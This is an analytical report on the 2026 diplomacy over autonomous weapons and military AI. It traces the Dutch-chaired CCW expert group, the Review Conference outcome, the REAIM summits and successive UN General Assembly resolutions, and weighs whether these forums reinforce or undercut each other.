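The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Dutch government called the result a significant breakthrough, and notes that the agreement was not binding. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that it was a "monumental result", but acknowledged that it "does not reflect the preferred outcome of any single delegation". He insisted that the concessions were not a loss and did not mean the work was complete.

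Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made over the three years, though it still considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria was more specific, saying that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

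These accounts are compatible. The group had never agreed on a definition before, and the military powers accepted this one. But the states that wanted the least could wait until the last week to set conditions for their agreement, because by then everyone else had spent three years on a text that a single objection would block. In den Bosch could not prevent this. He could have let the group fail and sent the stronger draft to the Review Conference under his own name, but his preference for a broad agreement and his mandate were both reasons not to.

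### The Review Conference

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In den Bosch handed over the report as "outgoing Chair" and promised his support in that role and in his national capacity. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni.

Governments had already set out what they wanted. Switzerland said in September that merely extending the old mandate would not be enough. It favoured a binding instrument but was open to a mix of binding and political commitments. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open negotiations.

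Russia used the consensus rule to obstruct the procedure of the talks as well as their substance. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by NPR and Politico, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other states continued informally, as they had done in November 2024, but they still needed Russia's consent to adopt a text.

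Like Russia, the United States resisted, proposing five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules. The Europeans were divided too, with France proposing a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument" in place of a binding protocol. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a ban, according to the Swiss press report that Ziegler reproduces.

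Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal on Friday evening as the talks headed into overtime. Treaty supporters softened their position in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. The negotiators announced an agreement at 4:30 on Saturday morning. States will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under the laws of war, and a group of experts will report in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor rules out a legally binding instrument.

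The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward", Corriere del Ticino reported in *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), because the experts, who had been formulating elements of a possible instrument since 2023, would now begin to draft the instrument itself. That is more than the simple extension Switzerland had warned against, and two years is much shorter than the five Washington wanted. Switzerland also had an interest in judging the outcome favourably, since its own ambassador had presided.

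Stop Killer Robots regretted a "watered-down mandate" and described the outcome as the lowest common denominator. Campaigners compared it with the treaty negotiations that most governments had supported and the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half full or half empty.

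The campaigners are right about the legal position, since Russia and the United States can still insist in 2028 on a non-binding document. The work has moved on, as the Swiss say, but by less than the word "drafting" suggests, because In den Bosch's group had already spent more than two years editing a common text line by line. Its successor must now work without an answer to the question the group had to leave open in 2023.

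## How Dutch diplomacy connected REAIM to the weapons talks

REAIM and the GGE are connected mainly through the Dutch foreign ministry, which helped found REAIM and whose disarmament ambassador chaired the GGE. The two forums have no formal link. Since 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea have also brought military AI to the UN General Assembly, and the resulting resolutions are the best-documented connection between the forums. There is much less evidence that in den Bosch personally shaped REAIM, or that either forum changed the other's texts.

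### In den Bosch's own record on REAIM

There is little public record of in den Bosch's part in REAIM. In the published accounts of the summits, ministers spoke for the Netherlands, Ollongren in The Hague and Brekelmans in A Coruña. REAIM also predates his posting, since the government had announced the first summit to parliament in June 2022. Six weeks after he took office, the Dutch delegation told UN members about the coming conference (Kingdom of the Netherlands, *UN General Assembly general debate*, 2022).

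The clearest evidence of his involvement is a UN side event on 16 October 2025, where the Global Commission on REAIM presented its report. According to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025), in den Bosch gave opening remarks as Dutch ambassador, mentioned that the Netherlands had tabled a new resolution on military AI, and invited feedback on the report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also spoke. One of the red lines she identified in the report was a ban on AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously. The GGE deals with the same subject, and the ban appears stricter than anything the group later adopted. The UN's account includes no comment on the ban from in den Bosch, who was still chairing the GGE and had to stay neutral there.

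His general statement to the First Committee that month, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* (2025), covers the GGE and the military AI resolution one after the other but does not name REAIM. He said CCW members showed "a shared commitment to make tangible progress" on autonomous weapons. He was much harsher about the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament, and urged states to stop trying to settle every issue before negotiating.

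The Kingdom of the Netherlands' speech of the previous year, *UNGA 1C*, had been warmer about REAIM. In it, the Netherlands congratulated South Korea on the Seoul summit and said "it is also time" to bring military AI to the UN. The ministry published the speech under the title of the permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the post In den Bosch held, so he probably gave it himself.

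As chair of the GGE, he had good reason to keep REAIM out of the talks. He opened the last session by reading out the group's mandate and adding "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript. Russia, whose consent he needed, was hostile to the REAIM summits. The Dutch government was less careful to separate his role as chair from its own. When the GGE agreed its text, foreign minister Berendsen wrote that the Netherlands had helped shape it "in its capacity as Chair", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

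### Cross-references between the texts

The states that endorsed the Pathways to Action in 2026 "note" the GGE's "ongoing work" in paragraph 3, along with the first two UN resolutions on military AI. In paragraph 2 they describe REAIM as a place to develop ideas that "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". The wording is polite but very weak. The states do not support the GGE's draft, ask the group to finish on time or take a view on a treaty anywhere in the full text, which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

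Any influence of REAIM on the GGE is harder to show. The GGE's description of an autonomous weapon grew out of its own discussions over several years, according to Alexander Blanchard and three colleagues at SIPRI. The GGE's elements and the Pathways both include legal reviews and precautions throughout a system's life, but governments and their lawyers were discussing these before the first REAIM summit, so the resemblance does not show that the GGE borrowed from REAIM.

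### The resolutions on military AI

Taking the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, opened the discussion to governments missing from the REAIM summits. The summits' hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and many other governments had stayed away.

The first resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect the views of governments and others on military AI and to write a report, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This left autonomous weapons to the GGE. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, notes that his report the following year was his first on military AI. Sources differ on the vote. HCSS gives 159 in favour, 2 against and 5 abstentions, while the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman gave 161, 3 and 13. The difference could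 arise because the Assembly votes on such texts twice, first in committee and then in full session. Or Noorman may have quoted the result for a separate resolution on autonomous weapons from the same autumn.

The second resolution, 80/58, which UNODA dates to 1 December 2025, set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate introduced the draft in the First Committee on 6 November, describing a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint and counting 63 co-sponsors, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Kim van der Sluis, a policy officer at the Dutch mission, said in another *UNGA 1C80* statement (2025) that the talks should be open to companies, academics and civil society as well as states. The sponsors were trying to give the UN talks the same mixed membership as REAIM.

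In the same debate, Russia complained that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the concept of responsible use, and that it favoured non-inclusive formats, above all the REAIM summits. Iran called the term "responsible application" ambiguous and abstained. Belarus also abstained, and wanted states to discuss military AI in existing bodies such as the GGE. These complaints are better evidence of REAIM's influence than the sponsors' speeches, because the critics identified the vocabulary and references that the sponsors had put into a UN text.

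The United States and Russia voted against the second resolution, while China voted for it, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis written shortly after the Geneva talks. The United States argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. A year earlier, under a different president, it had endorsed the Seoul summit's document.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

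The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). UNODA's agenda (2026) lists opening remarks by representatives of the Netherlands and South Korea but does not name them. Over thirteen sessions, participants discussed the meaning of "AI in the military domain", then each stage of a system's life, and then nuclear weapons, cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and accidental escalation. They had only one hour for existing and proposed rules.

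Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, write in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that the purpose was to complement the talks on autonomous weapons, not replace them. They welcomed the attention to decision-support systems but found the discussion too narrow in other ways. Delegates talked mostly about the laws of war and said little about human rights law. For example, they treated surveillance data as a technical input, although an army needs a legal basis to collect the data on faces and movements that its software uses to build a target list. Most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part, so the discussion did not fully reproduce REAIM's mixed membership, although the sponsors had made room for it.

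The United States did not attend. Russia attended and called REAIM "destructive". It did not rule out a UN dialogue on military AI, as long as decisions required consensus and all the major powers took part. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. Just Security's analysts thought this choice might be mischievous, because American objections had kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026.

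Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone. Many saw an open-ended working group, which any member may join and which meets over several years, as the obvious form, but the participants did not agree on this. The First Committee would vote in October, before the CCW's Review Conference decided the GGE's future in November. Governments could therefore either start a second process without knowing what would happen to the first, or delay the second by a year.

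The sponsors chose something in between. Their third resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The First Committee adopted it on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. The name suggests more than another three-day exchange but less than a negotiation. The Global Commission on REAIM had recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue between states. The Dutch and South Koreans have pursued that idea at the UN, although their own summit's document, the Pathways to Action, left it out. They may not have taken it from the commission, since the secretary-general's report recommended much the same.

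The full Assembly must still approve the resolution after the committee vote, although the Korean government's news site announced that the UN had adopted it. By 4 December the Assembly had passed at least one other text on international security, a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). It is unclear whether the Assembly had also voted on the military AI resolution, but its approval is hardly in doubt because it received 171 votes in committee.

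### Which forum covers which system

The division of labour is easiest to see with a program that searches drone footage for military vehicles and recommends targets to an officer, who decides whether to order an artillery strike. SIPRI's researchers concluded from an earlier draft that the GGE's working description would not cover such decision-support systems. The December 2025 version would not cover them either, because the program has no weapon and a person intervenes before anyone fires.

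The final text of September 2026 classifies a system by what it can do, whatever its intended purpose. If the army connects the program to a gun that can also fire without the officer's approval, the combination probably meets the description, even if the crew always waits for that approval. The program does not meet it if it only sends a list of coordinates to a screen.

An autonomous drone falls under both documents. Suppose an operator tells it to look for tanks in a certain valley, and the drone finds them and chooses which to strike. The drone still fits the GGE's description, because a note in the group's December draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), says that a person may set the parameters of the target without excluding the system.

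| System | GGE elements | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Program that recommends targets on a screen | Outside | Inside: it should support an officer's judgement, not replace it |
| The same program connected to a gun that can fire without approval | Probably inside | Inside, with a legal review of the weapon |
| Drone that chooses which tanks to strike | Inside | Inside, with a legal review of the weapon |

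For the drone, the GGE's members agreed on a requirement of control and human judgment. The Pathways add practical advice, such as assessing the risk of unexpected behaviour before deployment (paragraph 14) and keeping digital evidence for investigators to use after a failed attack (paragraph 20). Neither document creates a new legal duty, but states could still turn the GGE's elements into a binding protocol. Nobody is drafting a treaty on the program. Existing law applies to the officer who relies on it, and beyond that there are only voluntary recommendations and a dialogue.

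There is a practical argument for leaving decision-support software out of the GGE. SIPRI's researchers warn that adding it could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and take the group "back to square one". States can discuss the software in a second forum without that risk, but that forum's process is looser than the one for weapons that strike on their own, even though the software recommends whom officers should strike.

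### Whether the forums help or hinder each other

The Dutch argue that each forum does something the others cannot. In the IGF transcript of the 2024 panel, Noorman said the UN resolution would start a dialogue among states that was independent of REAIM, and that the two would "complement each other". HCSS, which ran the secretariat of the REAIM commission, argues that coordinated forums can "reinforce rather than duplicate each other" and cites the 2024 resolution as an early example.

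One objection critics make is that overlapping processes demand too much effort. Just Security's analysts warn that having several is unlikely to help states agree on anything close to a binding instrument. They point to "process fatigue" after a series of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. SIPRI's researchers see some value in parallel talks, since one may succeed where another fails, but think that states could waste much of the work if the same political disputes arise in each.

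The evidence so far only partly supports this worry. The GGE finished its report on time while REAIM and the UN exchanges were going on, and support for negotiating on the basis of its text kept growing. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states backed the separate resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. That was nearly as many as voted for the one on military AI. Governments could evidently support both, but voting takes a delegation almost no work. The burden will be heavier from 2027, when the same small teams of disarmament diplomats may have to prepare for a REAIM summit in Nairobi, a structured dialogue and the GGE's drafting sessions.

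The other objection is that voluntary texts give governments an easier way to look responsible. Joris and colleagues come close to it when they warn that talk of "responsible" and "ethical" use may distract from states' existing legal duties. They argue that ethical principles cannot substitute for the law. Dutch officials have answered this objection less directly than the charge of duplication. Their emphasis on gradual steps implies that voluntary norms are a step towards law, and some people in REAIM clearly see it that way. Jimena Viveros, a member of the REAIM commission, told the 2024 panel that states "absolutely need a binding treaty" on autonomous weapons. In September 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented military AI guidelines to the General Assembly and urged states to sign a binding agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to WORLD's *Netherlands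 asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025).

Less than five months later, the REAIM summit in Spain adopted a document with no paragraph on nuclear weapons. The Dutch had asked for more on this subject than on any other, so the document was a step backwards if voluntary texts are supposed to lead towards law.

South Korea is the best test of the objection. It co-founded REAIM, hosted the second summit and has co-sponsored all three resolutions. In September 2025 it convened a high-level Security Council debate on AI. At the side event with in den Bosch, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Si-jin Song, argued for a gradual approach because technology moves faster than policy. In November 2026 two EU diplomats told Politico that South Korea was among the countries resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, as Stanciuc reported. That claim warrants some caution because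 it comes from unnamed officials whose governments are on another side of the argument.

If it is right, South Korea has promoted voluntary norms while opposing a treaty, which is what the critics fear. But the summits cannot have turned South Korea against a treaty, because in March 2022, almost a year before the first one, it joined the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada in proposing non-binding principles and good practices to the GGE. The summits may have made its position more comfortable by giving it a leading role in the governance of military AI that did not require it to support a treaty.

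The other countries show no simple pattern either. Britain, Japan and Turkey endorsed the Pathways to Action and, according to the same diplomats, also resisted binding rules. Russia and the United States resisted them without endorsing the Pathways. The Netherlands, the other founder, announced the first summit in the same letter that accepted the case for banning fully autonomous weapons. A government's support for REAIM is weak evidence of whether it wants a treaty, which is awkward for both the critics and the Dutch. After three summits, no state has clearly come to accept binding rules because it first endorsed voluntary ones.
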